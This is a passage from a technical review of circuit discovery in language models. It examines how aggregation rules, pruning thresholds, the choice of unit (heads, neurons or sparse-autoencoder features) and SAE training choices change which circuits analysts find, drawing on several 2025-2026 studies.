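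The rules also differ in how much they depend on the sample. A common check is the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the old one at random with replacement, so some prompts can repeat and others can be left out. About 33% of such draws from these five prompts miss prompt 5. B then scores zero everywhere, and the mean selects A and C instead of A and B. The median's choice changes in only about 6% of draws. But it is stable here because B's effect on prompt 5 alone doesn't change B's median score. The median would still exclude B if that effect were 200 instead of 2, so a stable circuit can still be missing something important.

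### Where to cut

Write S(e) for an edge's combined score. The simplest cuts keep a fixed number of edges or everything above a threshold:

C = the n edges with the largest |S(e)|, or C = {e : |S(e)| ≥ τ}

Neither rule checks that the kept edges connect to each other. If no kept edge feeds into a component, it receives only corrupted input, and keeping its outgoing edges has no effect. Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit with a greedy search, then repeatedly remove components that have no inputs or no outputs until every remaining component has both.

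This tidying can matter more than the budget. In one of their tasks, subject-verb agreement, the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". When they allowed EAP 100 or 200 edges on this task, the tidying removed all of them. With a budget of 1,000 edges, EAP kept 807 and EAP-IG kept 916. Hanna and colleagues trace much of EAP's trouble to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which a faithful circuit needs and which the other methods scored highly.

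Another common rule is to take the smallest circuit that reaches a target faithfulness. This assumes that faithfulness improves steadily as edges are added, but on a single prompt it may not. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) measures unfaithfulness as the distance of the faithfulness score from 1, so 0 is perfect. On one subject-verb prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, but adding more edges raised it to around 80, so an analyst who stopped at 31 edges would have relied on a lucky score. Wu and colleagues instead give each circuit the worst score found at its own size or any larger size tested.

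### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the combined effect of these choices. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on the IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement tasks.

In GPT-2 small, an edge's exact effect varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise. Averaging reduces this noise. When the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. That is precise enough to identify a dominant edge, but not to rank edges whose scores differ by 1%, and the circuit's cut-off may fall among such edges.

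They then ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap resamples, on freshly generated datasets, and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives their averages and the averages over the five model-task combinations that all three tests cover. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Change to the prompts | Jaccard index, published | Jaccard index, shared cases | Circuit error, published | Circuit error, shared cases |
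|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 | 0.38 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

Comparing only the shared cases is fairer, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. Leaving that task out lowers the bootstrap's index further and removes most of paraphrases' apparent advantage in error over fresh datasets.

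Resampling the data made the circuits in Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap experiment differ from each other, but it doesn't seem to have made them any worse. In a separate experiment on the method's settings, the default settings gave almost the same error without resampling. For the instruction-tuned Llama on IOI, the error was 69% in both experiments, and the other cases agree to within about two percentage points. The bootstrap's high error therefore doesn't seem to be a sign that the circuits generalize badly to small changes in the data, as Méloux and colleagues conclude.

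The gap between the bootstrap and fresh datasets is also strange. Statisticians use the bootstrap because averages over its samples should vary about as much as averages over fresh datasets of the same size, even though repeats leave each bootstrap sample with only about 63% of the original's distinct prompts. The drop from 0.75 to 0.43 therefore suggests that the datasets differed in some other way, such as size or variety. For IOI, Méloux and colleagues used both an existing dataset and a prompt generator, and the two Llama models' errors were three to four times higher under the bootstrap than on fresh datasets. The figure of 0.561 shows that circuits can change a lot between samples, but it is an unreliable estimate of how much they usually do.

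### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and varied the method. They ran the instruction-tuned Llama under seven settings per task and compared each circuit with a "median circuit", which was one of the seven on every task. The lowest index was 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on IOI.

These circuits have only 3 to 33 edges across the three tasks. On IOI, the two circuits have 9 and 6 edges and share one of 14 distinct edges, giving an overlap of 1/14. On Greater-Than, they have 10 and 28 edges and share three, giving 3/35.

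The two Greater-Than circuits differ in two settings. The 10-edge circuit comes from taking medians and ablating with resampled activations, while the 28-edge circuit comes from taking sums (which rank edges as means do) and ablating with averages. A third circuit, from sums and resampled activations, helps separate the effects of these changes. It has 16 edges, and its index with the 28-edge circuit is 0.571, or 16/28. The 28-edge circuit therefore contains all 16 edges, and changing the ablation only changed how many edges were kept. This also means the 10-edge circuit can share at most three edges with the 16-edge one, so changing only sums to medians gives an index of at most 3/23, or 0.13.

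The same comparison is possible for most of the other cases that Méloux and colleagues report:

| Overlap between sum and median | Greater-Than | IOI | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | at most 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | no result | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 small | no result | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Changing the aggregation rule can replace nearly the whole circuit or leave it unchanged. For IOI in GPT-2 small, sums and medians select the same 20 edges, so a researcher who checked only this standard case would wrongly conclude that the choice of rule doesn't matter. The other perfect score is weak evidence that the rules agree, because GPT-2 small's subject-verb circuit has only one edge.

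The index exaggerates some of the disagreement. If two circuits of n edges differ by one swapped edge, their index is (n − 1)/(n + 1). That is 0.94 for 33 edges, but 0.75 for seven and 0.5 for three, so one borderline edge can push a small circuit below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose as a bar for stability. A difference in size also lowers the index, even when one circuit contains the other. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, one setting produced 448 edges and another produced 7. The larger circuit contains all seven edges of the smaller, but their index is only 7/448, or 0.016.

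A bigger problem is that many of these circuits don't do the task. The instruction-tuned Llama's five IOI circuits that used resampled activations have between 3 and 12 edges, and some barely overlap, yet all five disagree with the full model on 69% of prompts and have the same KL divergence to two digits. Such different circuits would hardly fail to the same degree if their edges carried the behavior. Probably so little passes through these edges that the activations filling in the rest of the model determine the output. The search procedure may explain this, since it starts with 30 edges and stops growing the circuit as soon as a path connects input to output. Hanna and colleagues, by contrast, looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, or roughly 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small, that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. Méloux and colleagues show convincingly that the first few edges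 depend on the settings, but it is less clear from their data how much the settings would change larger, working circuits.

Even among working circuits, overlap doesn't reliably indicate whether two circuits do the same job. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a capital's country with one for naming a word's category (e.g. diamonds are gems). Their components had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.20 on the category task.

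In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted the prompts by adding random noise to their embeddings, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits in GPT-2 small changed with the strength, and their overlap was most erratic near 0.2. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that weak and strong noise may affect different components, so some of this variation comes from measuring different things. But few researchers would have a reason to choose 0.2 over 0.1 or 0.5, and readers of a study that uses only one strength can't tell whether the choice mattered.

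The methods select edges from the same small pool but differ in which ones they include. Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts, aggregation, ablation, scoring and pruning together for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The most frequent edge, from the layer-10 MLP to the output, was in 91.5% of the circuits, but only four edges were in more than 80%, according to their list of frequencies.

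### How much better scoring can fix

Wu and colleagues argue that some of this variation comes from a flaw in EAP-IG. The method multiplies an edge's average slope by the total change in its activation, a calculation based on the activation changing at a steady rate as the input moves from corrupted to clean. Suppose instead that an edge's activation changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three equal steps, with slopes of 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, but EAP-IG multiplies the average slope, 2/3, by the total change, 5/3, and gives it a score of about 1.11. A second edge with a steady effect of 1 gets a score of 1, so EAP-IG ranks it below the first edge even though its true effect is larger.

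Their replacement, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change during that step. With aₖ for the activation after k of K steps from the corrupted input to the clean one,

CEAP(e, x) = Σₖ (slope at step k) · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

This gives the correct 2/3 in the example. Wu and colleagues prove that when a model's output is a plain sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by their true effects. Real transformers are more complicated, so the proof gives reason to expect better rankings but doesn't guarantee them.

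To test it on four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, they drew four separate sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. CEAP therefore makes circuits more consistent across samples, but it doesn't clearly make them more likely to be right.

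No scoring method will remove the variation if the model itself uses different edges for different wordings. Wu and colleagues looked for this by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from several sentence templates. In GPT-2 small, the subject-verb circuits fell into two groups of templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. In one case, they ran the circuit for a prompt beginning "The senators like to watch television shows and" on a prompt from another template. The first prompt's circuit favored the wrong verb form by 0.22 in probability, while the second prompt's own circuit favored the correct form by 0.07.

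This is hard to reconcile with the index of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrases. One likely reason is that they averaged scores over a whole dataset before cutting them into a circuit, which can hide differences between individual prompts. Their paraphrases may also have changed the grammar less than Wu and colleagues' templates do. Either way, averaging over several templates risks blending separate mechanisms into one circuit, as mixing two tasks does.

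Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. The abstract on the conference page for *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses the stronger word "impossible". However, their finding that the subject-verb templates fell into only two groups weakens this argument, because endless wordings don't require endless circuits if most wordings share one of a few. The result does rule out treating a circuit from one template as the circuit for the task.

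They also tried models trained with most of their weights at zero, which tend to have smaller circuits. They hoped these models would handle all templates in the same way, but the models didn't. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, circuits for different templates had an average index of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a comparable ordinary one.

They also found that a fixed edge budget is stricter on prompts where the model only weakly prefers the right answer. As the preference gets stronger, the scores of the top edges grow much more than those of the rest. When it is weak, the total score is spread more evenly over many edges, so a budget of, say, 800 edges captures a smaller share of it. Together with division by a small number, this accounts for most of the extreme unfaithfulness scores on single prompts. Wu and colleagues recommend averaging before dividing, as in the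 original IOI study.

### Voting across thresholds

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stable core of edges may exist even when the rest of the circuit fluctuates. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, looks for such a core by varying the cut-off on purpose. The method starts from an attribution graph, a map of how learned features influence each other and the output on one prompt. Analysts usually prune this graph with two thresholds, one for the share of total influence that the kept features must cover and one for the share that the kept edges must cover. CIRCUS prunes the same graph under B different pairs of thresholds and gives each edge an inclusion frequency:

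s(e) = (number of pruned graphs that contain e) / B

An edge is core if it survives every time (s = 1), contingent if it survives at least half the time, and noise if it survives less often than that.

If each looser threshold setting keeps everything that a stricter one keeps, the core is just the strictest circuit and the vote adds nothing. Parekh therefore crosses the thresholds, so that one setting keeps few features but many of their edges (0.6 and 0.99) and another does the reverse (0.9 and 0.95). With nine such settings, the average Jaccard index between two pruned graphs was 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. Each pair of graphs came from the same model, prompt and scores, so the thresholds caused all of this disagreement. It probably overstates how much two working analysts would differ, because Parekh chose the settings to contrast.

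The core was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs, yet it kept 81% of the total influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama. To test causation, Parekh took 20 prompts, replaced the core features' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved toward that answer. The output shifted by an average of 19.4 for the core, 6.8 for the same number of random features, and 1.6 for features matched on influence. Replacing every feature in the union shifted it by 34.2.

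This is good evidence that the core features matter, but weaker evidence that voting found them, because the test didn't include a circuit of similar size from a single threshold setting. An appendix also lists the same gap of 17.8 between core and matched features among analyses that used three settings. The circuits in the paper's main three-setting family are nested, so if the test used that family, its core was the strictest circuit. In the three-setting analyses, how often an edge was included was only weakly related to the effect of ablating it, with a rank correlation of 0.29.

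CIRCUS adapts stability selection, a statistical method that refits a model to many random subsamples of the data and keeps the variables that are chosen repeatedly. Under certain assumptions, stability selection limits the number of false discoveries. Parekh does not claim this guarantee for CIRCUS, because its thresholds are picked by hand rather than sampled at random. *Certified Circuits* (2026) is closer to stability selection because it runs an existing search method on subsamples of the data. This addresses sampling noise but does not vary the analyst's settings. Another approach combines the scores before cutting them into a circuit. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) pooled the scores of several search methods and did better on a benchmark than the individual methods did.

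An inclusion frequency also depends on which settings the analyst counts, as Parekh acknowledges. In the five-prompt example, the mean, the median and the mean absolute value each select two edges, and each edge is selected by two of the three methods, so no edge is core. If the analyst drops one of the methods, one edge becomes core: B without the median, A without the mean absolute value, or C without the mean.

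## Whether the unit is a head, a neuron or a connection

Most of the circuits so far were lists of edges between heads and MLP blocks. An analyst could instead search the same model for single neurons, or list the components and ignore how they connect. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) remark in *Position* that AI researchers often decide implicitly what to treat as basic. In a circuit study, that decision can determine whether two behaviors appear to share a mechanism.

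Suppose a model uses 50 of the 9,216 neurons in an MLP block for addition and a different 50 in the same block for naming the indirect object. The overlap between the two tasks, measured by the Jaccard index, is 1 if the analyst counts blocks and 0 if the analyst counts neurons. Choosing between components and edges can change the overlap in the same way. If one circuit connects head A to C and head B to D, and another connects A to D and B to C, the two circuits share all four heads but no edges.

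Real models show a milder version of this. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for grading tasks, such as scoring a review's sentiment or a sentence's grammar. In the two largest of their five models, circuits for different grading tasks had largely the same components but overlapped less in their edges. The top edges also differed between two halves of the data for a single task, probably because these models have several equivalent routes between the same components.

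### Consistency and specificity

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) proposes two criteria beyond the usual tests of removing a circuit and running it alone. A circuit is consistent if most of the same units matter across prompts, and specific if it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks.

They tested both on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the color of an object, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. Their five models have 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Component counts range from 234 to 1,188 per model, and MLP neuron counts from 229,376 to 350,208.

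For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani scored every unit and kept the top K%, which gave a circuit Cᵢ for prompt i. The task's circuit S then contains every unit that appears in at least P% of these prompt circuits. To measure consistency, they calculated how much of a typical prompt's circuit the task's circuit covers:

reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

If a prompt's circuit has 20 components and 18 of them are also in S, reuse for that prompt is 90%.

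Next, they set the units in S to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. Removing any large part of a model does some harm, so they also removed a random set of units from outside S, with the same number of units and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without S) / normal accuracy

The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy after removing its own circuit, minus the average drop after removing each of the other five tasks' circuits. A gap near zero means that the task depends no more on its own circuit than on the others.

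They scored the units with EAP-IG and again with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the usual slope with a modified one that needs only one backward pass. The table gives the results for K = 10% and P = 50%.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Neurons, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
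| Mean specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 29.4 | 5.4 | 26.8 |
| The same gap with averages instead of zeros | 1.6 | 36.1 | 6.9 | 30.7 |

An analyst who works with components would report one stable circuit that serves every task, while one who works with neurons would report separate circuits for separate tasks, made of units that mostly change from prompt to prompt. This difference appears with both scoring methods and both ablations, so neither choice explains it.

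### When 10% includes nearly every MLP block

Part of the contrast comes from using the same K for both units. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, and the top 10% is 24 components. On the average addition prompt, 23.7 of those 24 were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks drawn from the same 26 share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least 22/26, or about 0.85. High reuse and heavy overlap between tasks are therefore nearly guaranteed once MLP blocks score highest.

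The specificity gap has a similar problem. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so if removing almost every MLP block destroys performance on all six tasks, the gap will be close to zero whichever task's circuit the analyst removes.

The random control also fails here because the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, leaving none for a control that is supposed to have the same mix of components. The necessity of 0.56 therefore partly reflects that losing MLP blocks is worse than losing other components.

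Smaller budgets give a fairer test because they leave room for the task circuits to differ. At K = 5%, the circuits in Gemma 2 2B contain about 11 of the 26 blocks. Under EAP-IG, the gap at that size was still close to zero in every case except IOI in the two Gemma models. At K = 1% (3 components in Gemma 2 2B and 12 in the largest model), the addition circuit was specific in most models.

Addition also stood out when Li and Subramani required a component to appear on every prompt (P = 100%) and removed only the components that one task had and another lacked. Removing addition's exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components hurt accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. So a whole head or MLP block can be specific to a task, but in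 this study this was clear for only one of the six tasks.

The choice of P matters more for neurons than for components. Under EAP-IG, mean reuse of components fell to 60.8% at P = 85% and 38.5% at P = 100%, while neuron reuse was below 2% by P = 75% and practically zero by P = 85%. Li and Subramani say they feature P = 50% because it is the only threshold they tried where most neuron circuits have any reuse. A reader who saw only the results at P = 85% would conclude that these tasks have no neuron circuits.

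The low figure for neurons also depends on K. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is about 24,000 neurons per prompt, and many of them probably have tiny scores whose order is mostly noise. At K = 1%, or about 2,400 neurons, the number that appear on at least half of the prompts ranges from 37 for the hard science questions to 763 for the color questions. Reuse can therefore be at most 2% for the first task and 32% for the second. Increasing K to 30% dilutes the circuits and lowers the neurons' specificity gap from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

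Removing the recurring neurons did substantial harm on most tasks, so they matter even though reuse is low. IOI was the exception, as removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. A follow-up test in Gemma 2 2B, with learned features as the units, suggests why. Removing the features that IOI prompts had in common did no harm, but removing each prompt's own top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If neurons behave the same way, a circuit built from the neurons most prompts have in common will leave out those that determine whether the model answers John or Mary.

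### One task, two methods

Li and Subramani also compared the component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP produced for the same task, which had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56 with EAP-IG and about 0.38 with RelP. Which components were in a circuit therefore depended more on the scoring method than on the task.

The two methods tend to select different kinds of component. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of EAP-IG's circuits, while RelP selected many more heads. The comparison is imperfect because RelP, unlike EAP-IG, took its slopes only at the corrupted prompt. But both are ordinary ways to score components, and a reader given one circuit from each would probably think they came from different tasks.

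These figures also make it harder to interpret overlap between tasks. Earlier researchers found that IOI and a task about colored objects share 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani note that two tasks can also share a component because every task needs it. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six of their EAP-IG circuits. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which seems unlikely to be a step in an algorithm common to addition and science questions.

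### Different edges, nearly the same performance

Overlap can also mislead in the other direction, by making one mechanism look like several. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a task that hardly varies. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. It should continue with the target word. The copying rule is the same whether the words are common or rare.

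They made four sets of prompts from words in different frequency ranges, with word lengths matched, and a fifth set that followed the words' natural frequencies. They drew the prompts for each set three times and ran ACDC on each draw in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits from different frequency ranges came from noise in the search. Those circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, close to the 0.39 for circuits from two draws of the same range. The low overlap made the circuits look specialized. On average, only 27% of a circuit's edges were in the circuits for all five sets, compared with 74% in the smallest model.

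To test whether the remaining difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on the other sets' prompts. In the largest model, circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own set and 86% on the others. Edges that appeared in the circuits for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70M parameters. An analyst who kept only the edges common to all five would have recovered just 14% of that performance in the largest model.

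In another test, they started from the strict core and added back one set's remaining edges, which they describe as exclusive to that set. The average gain in accuracy on the other sets was 81–97% of the gain on the set's own prompts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the added edges probably included many that several sets share, and those would help on the other sets too. The gains equal the entire difference between the core and the full circuit, yet the same paper reports that edges exclusive to one set add almost nothing.

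Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization". Their evidence against large differences is good, but they go too far in calling the circuits "functionally interchangeable". In the largest model, circuits found using rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits found using more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. They attribute this asymmetry to the rare-word circuits being larger. In a second task, on subject-verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between frequency ranges, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

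There was also a small accuracy advantage, of 0.016 to 0.029, on a circuit's own set. They suspect that resample ablation caused it, because it disappeared with zero ablation. But with zero ablation, the three largest models could hardly do the task. With mean ablation, the advantage in those three models was 0.048 to 0.069, larger than with resample ablation but not statistically significant. A weak effect of word frequency is still possible.

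A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two known rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads harmed only copying and removing MLP blocks harmed only the memorized answers, which confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model.

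The same procedure separated the two rules in all six models. Circuits from repeated draws for one rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes it unlikely that the test missed a separate mechanism for rare words. However, copying and table lookup are very different mechanisms, so the control provides little evidence that the test would detect subtler differences in a trained language model.

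Good transfer between tasks also doesn't prove that their circuits are the same, since one circuit may contain more of what both tasks need. *GKnow* (2026) reports that a circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes was more faithful on a pronoun-based task than that task's own circuit.

### Edges that the search never selected

An analyst who has a list of edges can test it at two levels. In edge-level evaluation, the analyst ablates every edge that isn't on the list, which tests the circuit that the search found. In source-level evaluation, the analyst keeps all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one on the list, which tests a larger circuit.

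How much source-level evaluation enlarges a circuit depends on the model. Pythia-1.4B has 80,581 edges leaving 409 sources (its heads, its MLP blocks and the input), or about 197 edges per source. Selecting a single edge from a typical head therefore keeps nearly 200 edges under source-level evaluation. A circuit with 2–3% of the edges can easily include one from most components, and the analyst is then testing something close to the full model.

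Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level evaluation on the strict core, the edges common to all five sets. In the largest model, the core's accuracy was 0.12 at the edge level and about 0.97 at the source level, a gap of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. An analyst who used only source-level evaluation would have concluded that the core was nearly a complete circuit.

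The 85-point gap comes from a core that is missing most of what it needs, so it is close to a worst case. The full circuits in that model already averaged 88% accuracy at the edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points. Edge-level scores can also be the higher ones. In Miller and colleagues' re-test of the IOI circuit, ablating edges gave a higher score than ablating nodes, which is essentially how source-level evaluation works. This may be because the extra edges in a node-level test can also carry signals against the right answer. Source-level scores are therefore not a reliable upper bound, but they do describe a different circuit from the one listed.

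### How good a unit is the neuron?

Many researchers avoid analyzing single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies tested neurons unfairly by using the MLP's output, after the final matrix has mixed the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues instead use the values before that multiplication. The nonlinear function acts on each value separately, which makes training more likely to put meaningful information in individual values.

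One study compared neuron activations inside the MLP, the MLP's outputs and learned features as units for building circuits. It tested them on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence types with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs each. Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP's outputs. With RelP as the scoring method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the behavior. Circuits built from learned features were no smaller than those built from neurons.

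Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found one neuron whose description mentions state capitals and varied its strength on 50 such questions. On most of them, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This result is strong evidence that a single neuron can have a consistent and understandable effect.

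The larger circuit for the Dallas question involved more judgment. The automatic search returned 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. They had also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand, and chose a strength between −4 and 4 for each group when testing its effect. Five of the six groups changed the top answer in the expected way. The test supports the roles of those groups, but another analyst could have picked other neurons from the same 257 and explained the behavior somewhat differently.

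The 200 neurons are also not a complete mechanism, because the test replaced the other MLP neurons with their averages but left the attention heads running. Arora and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over all the training prompts before choosing the circuit, which produces a single list even if different neurons matter on different prompts. Li and Subramani checked whether the neurons differ between prompts and found that they mostly do, though on more varied tasks and with far larger selections. A few hundred neurons may well be enough for a task with fixed sentence templates without being the ones that matter most on any particular prompt.

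*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports a less favorable result. In Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, its neuron-level circuit kept 70% of the available units and got a perfect score in a patching test. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, it scored only 0.24, where 1 would match the full model. The component-level circuit scored 0.35. Neither unit did well on this harsher test, so the small circuits of Arora and colleagues may have succeeded partly because the ablation was gentler and the attention heads were left intact.

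The evidence that neurons are specific is stronger than the evidence that they are sufficient, and it extends to larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and selected the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each task. Two tasks from the same group shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different groups. Ablating one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its group and by 2.5% on tasks outside it.

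Two related tasks still share few neurons compared with the overlap between component circuits. An analyst could cite the 12.9% overlap as evidence that arithmetic and code use separate neurons, or the fourfold difference as evidence that they belong to one system. Han and colleagues make the second claim, and the ablations support it, because ablating neurons selected for one task affects related tasks much more than unrelated ones. But the search covered only MLP neurons, so it could not have found an attention head that all four groups depend on.

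## Sparsity penalties, dictionary size and seeds in sparse autoencoders

Unlike a model's neurons, which are the same for every analyst, sparse autoencoder features depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Each analyst has to train an autoencoder or download one, so two analysts studying the same model may start from different lists of features.

### From activation to features and back

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation h, such as the residual stream at one token, and turns it into a long list z of feature strengths. It then rebuilds the activation from that list:

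z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), and then ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder computes one number per feature, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder stores one direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, then sums the results and a constant vector. These directions form the dictionary, which usually has several times as many entries as h has dimensions.

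Training adjusts the weights over millions of activations to make this loss small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths times a weight λ that the analyst chooses. In an L1 SAE, σ only replaces negative numbers with zero, and the penalty keeps most strengths at zero. A TopK SAE has no penalty, and its σ keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so the analyst chooses the number of active features directly. In both types, L0 is the average number of active features per token.

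A stronger L1 penalty drops weak features even if the dictionary has room for them. Suppose a feature has true strength a, and its direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. If the penalty has weight λ, the loss is lowest when the feature's activation z is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, a strength of 1 shrinks to 0.7 and a strength of 0.3 shrinks to zero.

### Where the feature for "blue" goes

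*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of dictionary size with a model that represents three colors and three shapes. An SAE with six features can learn one for each color and one for each shape, while an SAE with nine can learn one for each combination, such as "blue square".

The L1 penalty favors the combinations. If "blue" and "square" each have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, using both incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" direction along the diagonal gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.

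An SAE with only three features could keep the colors and replace every shape with the average shape, or keep the shapes and replace every color with the average color. Both solutions have the same error, so which one the SAE learns could depend on chance.

| Dictionary | Active for a blue square | Features an analyst must ablate to remove "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 features, colors kept | blue | One |
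| 3 features, shapes kept | square | None exists |
| 6 features | blue, square | One |
| 9 features | blue square | Three |

Real dictionaries split features in a similar way. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier case in which one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text in a larger SAE. In experiments on GPT-2 small, they moved features one at a time from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse by duplicating features already there, and some of these duplicates resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once, as "blue square" would. When they trained a second SAE on the first one's directions, a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

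A larger dictionary adds information, splits some features and combines others. Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective and recommend trying several sizes. They also had to choose a similarity cut-off for sorting the features, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after exploring the data.

### A limit that is slightly too tight

An SAE with too few active features can mix features together even when its dictionary has room to represent them separately. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial activations from five known features. Each was active 40% of the time, so two were active at once on average, and one of them, A, was positively correlated with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then initialized an SAE with the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Its directions for the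 other four features each gained a positive component of A. When A was negatively correlated with the others, the component was negative.

An SAE can blend two features into one direction because this reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose the SAE activates feature B but cannot represent A separately, and A is present in 60% of these cases with strength 1. Leaving A out gives an average squared error of 0.6. Adding 0.6 times A's direction to B's lowers the error to 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. An analyst who later ablates "B" will also remove some of A and attribute the effect to B.

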